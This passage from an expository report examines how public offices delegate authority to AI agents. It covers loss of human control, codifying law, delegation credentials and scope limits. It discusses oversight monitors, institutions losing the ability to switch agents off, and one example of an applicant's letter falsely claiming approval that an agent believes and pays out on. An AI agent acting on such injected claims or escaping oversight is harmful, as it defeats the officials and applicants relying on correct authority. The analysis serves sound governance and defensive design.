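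Rohde expects failure to come gradually, through many decisions that are each defensible but together produce a result nobody wanted. In the hardship office, every refusal might pass its audit while refusals of self-employed applicants rose month after month. He proposes a "Governance Twin", a separate layer that monitors an agent as it runs, detects changes in the pattern of its decisions and lets people step in without having to approve each decision.

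The proposal is conceptual, and Rohde reports no test of it. He also overstates the importance of speed, since a payment limit built into the system holds however fast the agent works. His argument about the term "unreasonable" is more convincing, but in that case the monitoring layer would need its own standard for what counts as a worrying change, and someone would have to set and update it.

### Losing the ability to do without it

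An officer who finds a serious fault in the agent may have nothing to replace it with. This can result from a series of sensible choices. The office gives the agent the routine cases, so new officers no longer learn on them. Experienced officers retire, and the office does not replace them because the work is getting done. After some years, the director still has the legal right to switch the agent off, but applicants will go unpaid if she does.

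*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes in general terms how an organisation can keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper proposes testing whether the delegation can be reversed in practice. Maintaining fallback systems, preserving staff expertise and rehearsing the switchover would make reversal easier.

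In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue that AI harms institutions in three ways. First, it erodes expertise. An employee who takes over a job learns it and adapts it to new circumstances, and the institution loses this when it gives the job to software. Second, AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the points at which people reflect on a rule or dispute it. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by declining to report an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm. Third, AI isolates colleagues from one another, so they lose the solidarity and the practice in handling disagreement that institutions need in order to adapt.

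Hartzog and Silbey argue that these harms come from AI working as designed, and they call current systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions. They think Schmitz and Bryson's framework for keeping officials accountable is too demanding for people, who are under constant pressure to save money and finish quickly. But their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion. On the loss of skill, for instance, they cite a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, which is little evidence about whether an institution will survive.

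In *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* (2026), the law school dean Andrew Perlman argues that the original paper compares AI with institutions as they ought to work, when real ones often work badly and AI might sometimes help. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz is more sympathetic to the paper in a 2026 review for Jotwell, but he notes that people were losing their commitment to institutional roles and rules well before AI, which he compares to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire.

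Comparing similar offices that adopted AI to different degrees would help settle this. If the offices that automated most also became the slowest to change a bad rule, that would support Hartzog and Silbey. If all the offices declined at the same rate, Horwitz's older causes would be the more likely explanation.

Institutions have reversed automation before, which is the strongest evidence that control lost to software can be regained. Australia abandoned Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, and the Dutch court refused to accept the coded rule on travel expenses. The case of the Dutch student agency in the 1990s is harder to interpret. Many students complained, employees disliked what had become conveyor-belt work, and managers thought the agency had lost sight of the people it served. The agency redesigned its computer systems and relied on help desks, but did not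 bring back the officers who used to decide cases.

An office can take decisions back from its agent more easily while its staff still know how to make them, and it can test whether they do by switching the agent off for a day. If only three officers in the hardship office can still decide cases, and each decides 70 a day, 990 of that day's 1,200 applications will be undecided when the office closes.

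### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single offices to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well both because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and because these systems cannot run without people. They think we underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society that could run without people.

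States need workers to tax, officials to carry out policy, and soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. This gives even autocrats a reason to keep a good part of the population content. That reason weakens if AI does the work and generates the revenue. Holding back is hard because firms and states that insist on human involvement may lose to competitors that do not. All this can happen without a dramatic failure or an AI system that seeks power. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state does.

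As a small-scale example, suppose a minister orders the hardship office to refuse everyone who misses a single deadline. He has to take some notice if the officers object, because he needs them to process the claims. He has less reason to heed their objections if software does that work.

The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states can become more independent of the public. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, offers the English aristocracy as another comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

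Kulveit and colleagues do not expect one part of society to make up for people's loss of influence in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes. The state would therefore gain power over them.

Proposed measures of whether authority is passing to software in this way include the share of economic output that goes to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so a lasting fall would be notable. It would not confirm the theory by itself, because the theory also predicts that governments will then become less responsive to the public.

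In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument treats technology as the driver of history and people as onlookers. He says it includes feedback that speeds the process up but omits feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and shifts in public opinion. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

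This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or worldwide. It is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers had bargaining power because studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may formally keep these powers but doubts that the powers will remain effective. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines whether institutions can protect people, using a formal model of bargaining between humans and AI. In the model, institutions can protect the weaker side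 by increasing the stronger side's losses from conflict, but this is enough only while the AI's losses from conflict and its dependence on humans together exceed the share that humans need. The result assumes an AI that has wants of its own and bargains as a party, unlike the hardship office's agent.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions whether people need direct control over AI systems, and proposes a framework for how they might keep control of the things they care about without it. A public office already works partly this way. Its director relies on budgets, appeals and the power to change the rules, rather than controlling each officer's thinking. Those methods keep her in charge only if she can find out what is being done in her name and has another way to get the work done.

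## Writing law and institutional rules as code

Before software can apply a statute, someone has to rewrite it in a form that a computer can run. Researchers have been doing this since at least the 1980s and have found that some parts of a law translate far better than others.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules. She took two months and had no expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe the work in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. The first clause of the Act makes a child born in the country a citizen if at least one parent is a citizen or has settled there. In slightly simplified form, the rule for it looks like this:

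```
X becomes a citizen on date D under section 1(1) if
    X was born in the United Kingdom on D,
    D is 1 January 1983 or later, and
    on D, a parent of X was a citizen or was settled in the country.
```

To find out whether someone called Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion to its conditions. It asks the user for each missing fact, such as the name of Peter's father. If the user types "why", the program shows the rule that uses the answer.

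The first version of this rule had no section number and no date for when citizenship began. The team added both when they reached the third subsection, which covers people who are not citizens under the first two. Later they found that a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, so whether a man is legally someone's father can depend on the date. They had to revise every rule that mentioned parents. They saw no alternative to this kind of trial and error.

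Abandoned babies caused a harder problem. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". But Prolog, the programming language the team used, treats anything it can't prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualified, so a simple translation of the Act treats both as unqualified and denies the baby citizenship. This is the opposite of the result the Act was meant to produce. The team got around this by having the user confirm or deny some of the negative facts directly.

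The Act also contains vague conditions, such as being of "good character". The program treated these as met and attached them to its answer, so that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. Sergot and colleagues handled ministerial discretion similarly. One clause lets the minister extend a period from twelve months to six years in special circumstances. They wrote one rule for ordinary cases and another that applies only if the minister has decided that it should. The program could then work out the consequences of the minister's decision, but it did not predict or replace that decision.

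### Rules as Code

Governments have long run tax and benefit rules on computers, often using programs that staff or contractors wrote after the law passed. The OECD report *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020) proposes that governments themselves produce an official version of their rules that machines can use, an approach known as Rules as Code. Some teams convert existing laws, while others draft the code and the legal text together.

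Two of the main tools are OpenFisca, an open-source engine for calculating taxes and benefits, and Catala, a programming language for law. Statutes tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that Catala's design follows this pattern. Each piece of Catala code sits beside the statutory text it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Catala version of the French family-benefit rules matched the official simulator and revealed a rule that OpenFisca had left out.

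New Zealand began its Better Rules programme in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year. *Law at the Speed of AI* also reports that the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, and that the Australian state of New South Wales coded a regulation on community gaming in 2020 and built a compliance tool on it.

Old code can be hard to update. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how the French tax authority applied a tax code of about 3,500 pages using a fragile program in a custom language from 1990. Researchers had to reverse-engineer the language before they could modernise the system. Bae reports that their replacement passed all 476 usable official test cases for 2018.

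Writing such programs by hand is expensive. Direct File, the US tax agency's online filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do similar work. A model turned each box on the US tax forms into a small function. The researchers ran the code on sample returns, compared every box with the correct value, and had the model rewrite any function that was wrong. They then tested the finished code on new returns that accountants had prepared.

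OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38 percent of the returns right when it calculated the tax directly, and 66 percent with web search. When it wrote code instead, the code got 95 percent right after a single pass and 100 percent after repairs. Most of the other models did worse, but the best result shows that a model can now code a large body of detailed instructions almost without help. Han and colleagues chose forms partly because they need much less interpretation than statutes. The tax agency had already decided what the law meant and written it out for ordinary taxpayers.

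Bae gave models the relevant legal provisions and had them write rules deciding whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules that agreed with Bae's own coding of the law 98.9 percent of the time, but with the status companies had disclosed in their annual reports only 89.0 percent of the time. Bae's own rules matched the disclosures about as often, at 89.1 percent.

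Misreading the law probably accounts for only part of this gap, because the companies assessed themselves and sometimes made mistakes, and Bae's rules left out ownership tests for which he lacked data. But the two scores show a weakness in the usual way of checking legal code. A program based on a misreading of the statute will get full marks from a grader who misread it in the same way.

### Coding a power

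The hardship office also needs rules about who can change what people are owed. Logicians call this ability a power and distinguish it from a duty. A duty requires someone to do something, such as reply to an applicant within fourteen days, and a person can break it. A power lets someone create a new legal situation. When an officer approves $800, the applicant becomes entitled to money she was not owed before, but if the office cleaner types the same approval, the applicant is still owed nothing.

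Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, one of the team that coded the Nationality Act, proposed a way to formalise powers in 1996. They built on the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C". A raised hand counts as a bid in an auction room but not on a bus. Jones and Sergot write this relation as

A ⇒ₛ B

which means that A counts as B within institution *s*. In the hardship office, A might be "an authorised officer signs an approval for $800" and B "the office awards the applicant $800". A is an ordinary event that a camera or a server log could record. B is an institutional fact, which exists only because the office's rules attach that meaning to A. The subscript is needed because the same signature would achieve nothing in the tax office next door.

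This notation separates powers from permissions, which are easy to confuse in software. Suppose a manager tells an officer to approve nothing over $1,500 this month, but the officer approves $1,800 anyway. She has disobeyed her manager, but the award may still be valid because the statute allows $2,000 and nobody has changed her delegation. A programmer who makes the system reject anything over $1,500 has turned an instruction to staff into a limit on what applicants can receive.

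The formula also works if a program replaces the officer. The office could adopt a rule that an award exists whenever its AI agent writes "approved" in the register. A deeming provision in a statute could have a similar effect. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, could then send the money automatically. The logic would also allow a rule naming a dishonest contractor who had added himself to the file.

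The formula therefore specifies who holds a power but not why they should hold it. Adding more rules only defers the question. One rule might specify that the director's signature appoints officers, and another that the minister's signature appoints the director, but eventually the coder has to enter a rule as given. The case for accepting that rule depends on the arguments about legitimacy and democratic mandate that the logic leaves out.

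### The hardship clause in code

The office's main rule could look like this:

```
Officer O can award X dollars to applicant A on date D if
    the director's delegation to O is in force on D,
    X is no more than 2,000, and
    refusing A would be unreasonable.
```

A computer can check the first two conditions against a register and a number. But even the $2,000 limit requires a decision, because it could apply to each payment or to each person. As written, the code would let an officer pay the same applicant $2,000 on Monday and again on Tuesday. Once someone with the authority to decide has done so, adding their answer takes one more line of code.

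The third condition is much harder. A hypothetical applicant earned $1,450 last month, her employer closed last week, and her rent is due in nine days. The office has four main ways to apply the word "unreasonable" to her case, and each gives discretion to different people.

| Method | Result for this applicant | Who exercises the discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: pay anyone who earned under $1,200 last month | Refused | Whoever chose last month's income as the test and $1,200 as the limit |
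| Statistical score: pay if a tribunal would probably overturn a refusal | Refused, because the score is 38 percent and the cut-off is 50 | Whoever chose the prediction and the cut-off, and the tribunals that decided the past cases |
| Language model: ask it whether refusal would be unreasonable | Depends on the model, its instructions and the documents it receives | The model's developer and whoever wrote the instructions |
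| Referral: send the case to an officer | Depends on the officer | The officer, and whoever decides which cases reach her |

Anyone can read the threshold rule, so its error in this applicant's case is easy to see. A score can include more facts, but someone still has to choose the cut-off, and lowering it from 50 to 35 percent would get her paid. Of the automated methods here, only the language model could account for the employer's closure without anyone having planned for it, but the office would no longer know in advance what its own test is.

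Standards like this can also change while their wording stays the same. Bae examined German health insurers' decisions about hospitals that perform fewer than the required minimum of certain procedures. An insurer that has "justified substantial doubts" can reject a hospital's case for continuing. Over four years, the share of these hospital sites that stayed entitled to perform the procedures rose from 34 to 64 percent. A program fitted to the first year's decisions would have been badly out of date by the fourth.

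Referral follows Sergot and colleagues' approach to ministerial discretion. The third condition of the rule becomes "O has found that refusing A would be unreasonable", and the program waits for her finding. The office could also set a threshold, paying the obvious cases automatically and sending everyone else to an officer, so that software never refuses anyone. If 230 of the day's 300 applications were paid automatically, the other 70 would be as many as one officer can properly examine in a day. This is probably the best of the arrangements for this statute, although the office would need four officers if applications rose to 1,200 a day in the same proportions.

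### When coders disagree

Even lawyers who follow the same statute closely may write different code. For *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to code parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, the assistants worked separately on the exceptions that allow "fair dealing" with a work for purposes such as research, criticism or satire. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately coded different sections of the Act. They had up to seven and a half hours for each week's coding.

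Witt and colleagues measured how much of the code each pair of coders had in common, first with the code as written and then after removing superficial differences in naming and format.

| Average overlap between coders | Week 1: no agreed terms | Week 2: agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

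The meeting seems to have helped, but it's unclear how much, because there were only three coders and they worked on different sections each week. The low figures also overstate how much the coders disagreed about the law, because two people can write a rule differently and still reach the same result in every case.

Some of the differences did matter. The Act lists five factors that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether a use for research or study is fair, and one coder did not record them as obligations. The coders also differed on the phrase "research or study", which one treated as a single idea and another split into several. A court had considered research and study separately, so treating them as one idea risked departing from the law. For words such as "reasonable", Witt and colleagues recommend marking the code to show that a person has to interpret them.

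In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models turn each of ten provisions of European Union law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. A program then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Among the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one combination. Pairs that shared more of their structure were only slightly more likely to disagree, so a reviewer can't tell whether two versions are equivalent from how similar they look.

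One disagreement concerned a system, sold for police use, that sorts people by race from their facial features. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act prohibited it and four allowed it. The versions differed on whether an exception for law enforcement stands alone or covers only lawfully acquired data, and European officials and civil-society groups disagree about the same clause. In another case, a model had misread a rule about the burden of proof in consumer contracts.

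The models had only the provision, not the guidance or case law a lawyer would consult, so they might agree more often in practice. The comparison also cannot detect mistakes that all the models share. Still, it suggests that a hardship office using a language model to interpret "unreasonable" could change its policy just by switching suppliers.

### Do programmers make policy?

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the classic warning about this, Danielle Citron argues that programmers inevitably change rules when they put them into code, and that neither the public nor the courts can review the changes. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. A programmer who narrows a rule while coding it skips that step, and the code then applies the narrower rule to people.

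The evidence since then supports much of this. Witt's coders had legal training and no political aims, and they still made choices that could affect the outcome of a case. The designers of the Dutch student grant system made similar choices about travel expenses. Calling every such choice "policy" overstates its importance, because many are trivial and an official could correct them in minutes, but someone has to examine the choices to know which ones are trivial.

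Supporters of Rules as Code can reply that officers make hidden choices too, and that published code at least puts them in the open. Writing the code can also expose gaps in the law. When Sergot and colleagues coded the rule on abandoned babies, they noticed that the parents might later turn up and be found not to qualify. The baby's citizenship would then have no basis, but the Act made no provision for this.

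Bae exposed a similar gap in Korean law by coding the rule. A 2014 amendment let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, but it was unclear whether they could then claim a further three-year grace period. Bae found no court ruling or official guidance on the point. The two readings gave different answers for 189 of the annual disclosures, and 130 of those matched the reading without the extra three years, though the companies' behaviour can't settle what the law means.

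Publishing the code doesn't fully answer Citron, because few people can read it. The tax program that Han and colleagues generated is more than 10,000 lines long. Worked cases are easier to check. Vernie and Grabmair had a language model turn each important disagreement into a short story that a lawyer could judge, and the hardship office could do the same for its legislators. Legislators don't need to know how to program to see that a woman whose employer has just closed gets nothing because she was paid last month.

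Citron proposes quality control in which officials investigate the system itself. She notes that working out a program's logic is expensive in any one hearing, although the correction may help many other people. Such checks can find errors before anyone appeals, but they can't make the office's reading of the statute final. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes that only courts can give an authoritative interpretation, and only of disputed provisions. Witt and colleagues add that Australian courts can't advise on a reading in advance. Until an applicant brings a case, the code decides her claim using the office's best guess about the law.

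## Recording identity, authority and consent in credentials

The hardship office's coded rule allows a payment only if an officer with a valid delegation approves it. When the payment system receives an order to pay $800 to applicant 417, it has to authenticate the order by establishing who sent it, and authorise it by checking that the sender has the right to send it. Both checks are harder when the sender is an AI agent using an officer's authority.

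### A logic for passing on authority

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, set out a logic for these checks and built a working system on it. In the logic, "A says s" means roughly that A has made the statement s. "A speaks for B" means that whenever A says something, we can treat B as having said it too. The logic includes these two rules:

```
If A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s.
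If A says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A.
```

The second rule lets one party hand its authority to another. Computers receive messages, not direct contact from people, so the reasoning starts with digital keys, the secret numbers that people and programs use to sign them. Suppose the officer starts her agent at nine o'clock.

| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer's key speaks for the officer | The office's directory of keys |
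| 2 | The officer's key says that the agent's key speaks for the officer | The grant she signs at 9:00 |
| 3 | The officer says that the agent's key speaks for her | Steps 1 and 2, first rule |
| 4 | The agent's key speaks for the officer | Step 3, second rule |
| 5 | The agent's key says "pay applicant 417 $800" | The signed order that arrives at 9:20 |
| 6 | The officer says "pay applicant 417 $800" | Steps 4 and 5, first rule |

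The officer is on the payment system's list of people who may order payments, so the system pays. A short program can check every step, and an auditor can repeat the check a year later. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions. If a thief has copied the officer's key, step 1 is false, but the system will still reach step 6.

In step 6 the officer "says" something about an applicant she may never have heard of. Lampson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that "A says s" means only that we can proceed as though A had said it. They justify the second rule by arguing that B could have asked A to make the statement directly. That argument is weaker for an AI agent, because the officer might have refused if asked about applicant 417.

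The grant in step 2 is also far too broad, because it lets the agent use all of the officer's authority, including her authority to appoint further agents. Lampson and colleagues therefore describe grants limited to certain statements or to a role. They also define a separate party, "B for A", which exists only if A delegates and B accepts. The payment system could then let the officer approve up to $2,000 but let "the agent for the officer" approve only $500.

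Lampson and colleagues suggest that such a delegation should last about 30 minutes unless A renews it. The officer can then stop the agent by not renewing. An agent that decides 300 cases evenly over a seven-hour day could still decide about 21 more before its authority ran out. Jobs that continue after the user logs out were harder to handle, and Lampson and colleagues did not work out the details. An agent that processes applications overnight has the same problem.

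### OAuth and the officer's token

Web services commonly use a standard called OAuth to grant limited access to a user's account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who wants an online calendar to read her itinerary from an airline. She could give the calendar her airline password, but then it could also cancel her flights. With OAuth, she logs in to the airline's service and agrees that the calendar may read her bookings. The service then issues a token, which the calendar presents with each request. The calendar never receives her password, and the token can expire.

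Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how a program can trade one token for another that it will use on someone's behalf. The hardship agent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "hardship-office-login",
  "aud":   "payment-system",
  "sub":   "officer-12",
  "act":   { "sub": "hardship-agent-3" },
  "scope": "approve-payment-max-2000",
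  "exp":   "10:00 today"
}
```

The office's login server issued this token ("iss") for use at the payment system ("aud"). The subject ("sub") is the officer whose authority the agent uses, and the actor ("act") is the agent. The last two lines limit what the agent may do and for how long. A real token would give the time as a count of seconds, and the server would sign the token so that the payment system could detect any changes.

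The "act" line makes this delegation, in which the agent represents officer 12 but keeps its own identity. Without it, the payment system would receive only the officer's identity, and the agent would be impersonating her. The standard allows both. If applicant 417 complains about a decision, a log based on the delegation token will show whether the officer or her agent made it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, South (2025) warns that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' and recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

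The standard leaves the meaning of "scope" to each service. The login server can treat "approve-payment-max-2000" as only a label, so somebody has to program the payment system to enforce the limit. According to Jones and colleagues, exchanging one token for another does not create a tight link between them, so revoking the officer's own token may leave her agent's token valid until ten o'clock.

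*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard from April, also notes that existing specifications do not classify actors by type. The payment system might therefore be unable to determine from the token whether "hardship-agent-3" is an AI agent or a fixed rule system.

### Identifying the agent and limiting what it may do

South and colleagues propose giving each service three credentials to check. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when its authority expires and possibly where to check for revocation.

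They illustrate the value of the second credential with a doctor whose AI agent logs in to a patient portal using the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text and misses a specialist's video assessment. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have prompted a person to watch the recording.

An agent's identity is hard to define because a supplier can replace the underlying model, and so change how the agent interprets "unreasonable", without changing its name, key or credential. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose tying an agent's identity to its model, its behaviour over time, its key and the person who delegated to it. That would help the office notice when the model has been replaced, but somebody would still have to decide whether the new model should keep the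 old one's authority.

South and colleagues would let users set an agent's limits in ordinary language. In their example, a user allows an agent to work on the folders for one project but not on financial folders. A language model turns the instruction into formal access rules, which the user checks before they take effect. The rules mostly cover resources, such as files and databases, because these are easier to list than tasks. Conventional software enforces the rules, so they still hold if someone tricks the agent.

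The hardship officer might write, "Approve payments up to $2,000, but leave the difficult cases to me." The first half is easy to translate into a rule. For the second, the model might write a rule that sends her every application over $1,500, which is precise but may not be what she meant by "difficult". South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the rules, and they leave testing the translation's reliability to future work. More recent systems extract rules from policy documents or derive them from the task. In their survey of this research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that whether these rules are correct still depends on whether the translation preserves the intended restriction.

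Even a correctly translated rule covers only the action it names. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to send it elsewhere. The hardship agent may need to read an applicant's bank statement, but passing it to an outside service for analysis is a separate disclosure.

They also argue that information can influence an agent's decision without giving anyone authority. Suppose applicant 417 uploads a letter containing the false statement "the officer has already approved $2,000", and the agent believes it and orders the payment. The token is genuine and the amount is within the limit, so every step of the 1992 derivation succeeds. To prevent this, the office would need to track where the agent's information came from and make sure an applicant's letter can't count as an approval.

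### The state of the standards

South's OpenID paper concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the services it uses, and the user is present. They work less well across organisations, or when an agent keeps working for days. For decisions that come up later, the paper recommends an existing protocol that sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent carries on with other work. This helps only if the user gets few enough requests to read them.

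Another gap concerns agents that serve a whole team. Suppose an officer may approve up to $2,000 and a trainee up to $500, and both give instructions to the same agent in a shared chat. The paper finds no widely used protocol for deciding whose permissions apply.

The US standards agency NIST is still at an early stage of this work. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper the agency published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give it no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses.

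The NIST centre responsible, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre is taking further feedback on a rolling basis and has not yet drafted a project description. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The concept paper limits the initial work to agents inside an organisation, which would cover the hardship office's own agents but not an agent that applies on an applicant's behalf.

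NIST has made more progress on the underlying technology. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Anyone who steals a simple token may be able to use it. NIST's general guidelines on digital identity also apply to agents, but Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that organisations writing to the agency generally agreed that those guidelines are incomplete for agents.

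### What a signature proves about consent

The officer passes on authority that belongs to her office, but when people let an agent spend their own money or use their own data, the question is whether they consented. South describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol records consent in signed documents called mandates. An Intent Mandate records the user's general instruction, and a Cart Mandate records approval of a particular purchase. The agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself if the user has authorised the purchase in advance and the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate.

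Suppose a tenant tells her agent to buy a heater for under $150 that will arrive by Friday. The agent buys a $140 gas heater with Thursday delivery, but her lease forbids gas heaters. The signatures can show that the instruction was signed with her key, that nobody altered it, and that the purchase met its conditions, but not that she realised it allowed a gas heater. The Cart Mandate can't show this either, because the agent produced it without asking her.

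If she had approved the heater herself, the record would be better evidence, especially if it included what was on her screen. If the screen showed only "Heater, $140", the record would be little evidence of whether she knew the heater used gas. South and colleagues say that a user's signature on a delegation token ensures that the user "knowingly" granted the privileges it lists. That claim is too strong, since people can sign things they have not read or have misunderstood.

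The law does not always hold people to what they appear to have agreed to. South and colleagues cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under certain conditions, the Act offers relief to someone who makes an error when dealing with an automated system that gives them no reasonable way to correct the error.

Consent also requires a real choice, which is a further problem for public offices. If the hardship office makes every applicant agree to automated checks of their bank account, someone whose rent is due on Friday will probably agree whatever she thinks of the checks. Even if her signature is authentic and she understands exactly what she signed, her consent would be a poor justification for them. The office would do better to rely on a statute that permits the checks.

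### When a platform refuses agents

A user may consent to an agent's actions even if the service the agent visits does not. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argued that the agent has the same permissions as the customer it acts for. Amazon said that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a platform's decision to refuse them.

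Under the rule of attenuation, a customer can't give her agent more authority than she has. People who accept that rule can still disagree about whether her right to use the account includes using it through a machine. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat this as a separate right, which lets an account holder have an automated proxy do what she may already do by hand. She must be able to revoke the proxy's access, and the proxy can't exceed her permissions.

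Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare three ways of allocating control. If platforms can exclude any agent, developers may not invest in useful ones. Suppose adapting an agent to a shop's website costs $10,000 and produces $16,000 in benefits. Once the developer has spent the money, the shop can demand half of the benefits by threatening to block the agent. The developer would then receive $8,000, which is less than it spent. A developer who expects this won't adapt the agent, and the net gain of $6,000 is lost.

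Giving users full control removes that threat but leaves developers with too little reason to prevent harm to others. An agent might overload a website or expose messages from a user's friends, who never agreed to let it read them. An agreement between the user and the platform does not count as the friends' consent.

Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met requirements such as explicit authorisation, revocability and limits on how often it makes requests. It could still exclude agents that failed. The supporting simulations are illustrative and do not estimate effects in any real dispute. Much would also depend on who wrote the requirements, since a platform that set its own could make them impossible for a competitor to meet.

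A public office has more reason than a shop to accept agents. A customer turned away by one shop can often buy elsewhere, but a hardship applicant has only one office to apply to, and she may need help with the form because of a disability. If the office lets a relative apply on her behalf, it needs a good reason to refuse software that she has properly authorised.

### What the token leaves out

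The officer's token was valid for "approve-payment-max-2000", but the statute gave her a more limited power. Bucci and Lu describe this gap between a grant of authority and its technical record. The officer's instructions might compare with her agent's token as follows.

| What the officer may do | What the token contains |
|---|---|
| Approve up to $2,000 | The limit |
| Pay only when refusal would be "unreasonable" | Nothing |
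| Pass applications from her own relatives to a colleague | Nothing |
| Ask the director when she is unsure | Nothing |

Some of these omissions are easy to fix. The office could add a list of the officer's relatives, and the payment system could reject orders that name anyone on it. Bucci and Lu recommend that the terms of a delegation travel with it from one system to the next, and that a system refuse to act when it can't verify that an action is authorised. But copying the statute's wording into a "purpose" field would achieve little, because the payment system can't determine whether refusing applicant 417 would be unreasonable.

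Bucci and Lu say automated systems do not replicate the judgement a human delegate would use to fill this gap. That is less true of current AI agents, which can interpret a vague term and ask questions about it. But an agent that misjudges its instructions may not realise it needs to ask, and its token will let the payment through.

The office could instead require two signatures. Lampson and colleagues' logic includes joint parties, which make a statement only if both members make it. The payment system could require both an order from the agent and a finding, signed with the officer's own key, that refusal would be unreasonable. This works only if the agent has no access to that key and no power to make findings in her name. The system could then verify that she had signed a finding for applicant 417, but not whether she had opened the file.

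## Keeping authority within limits along a delegation chain

The officer's token covered one step, from her to the hardship agent. That agent passes work to the income checker and the payment agent, and the income checker may call a data company's agent. The officer started only the hardship agent and may not know the others exist. Each payment still uses her authority, so the payment system needs a way to check every grant between her and the agent that sent the order.

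### Attenuation

Write S₀ for the officer's scope, meaning the set of actions she may take, and Sᵢ for the scope of the agent i steps down the chain. Attenuation requires that

Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

where "⊆" means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. If the officer may approve up to $2,000 for anyone, she can let the hardship agent approve up to $800, and it can let the payment agent send up to $800 to applicant 417 and nobody else. The payment system only has to compare each scope with the one before it. If every comparison holds, the last agent's scope lies within the officer's, however long the chain is.

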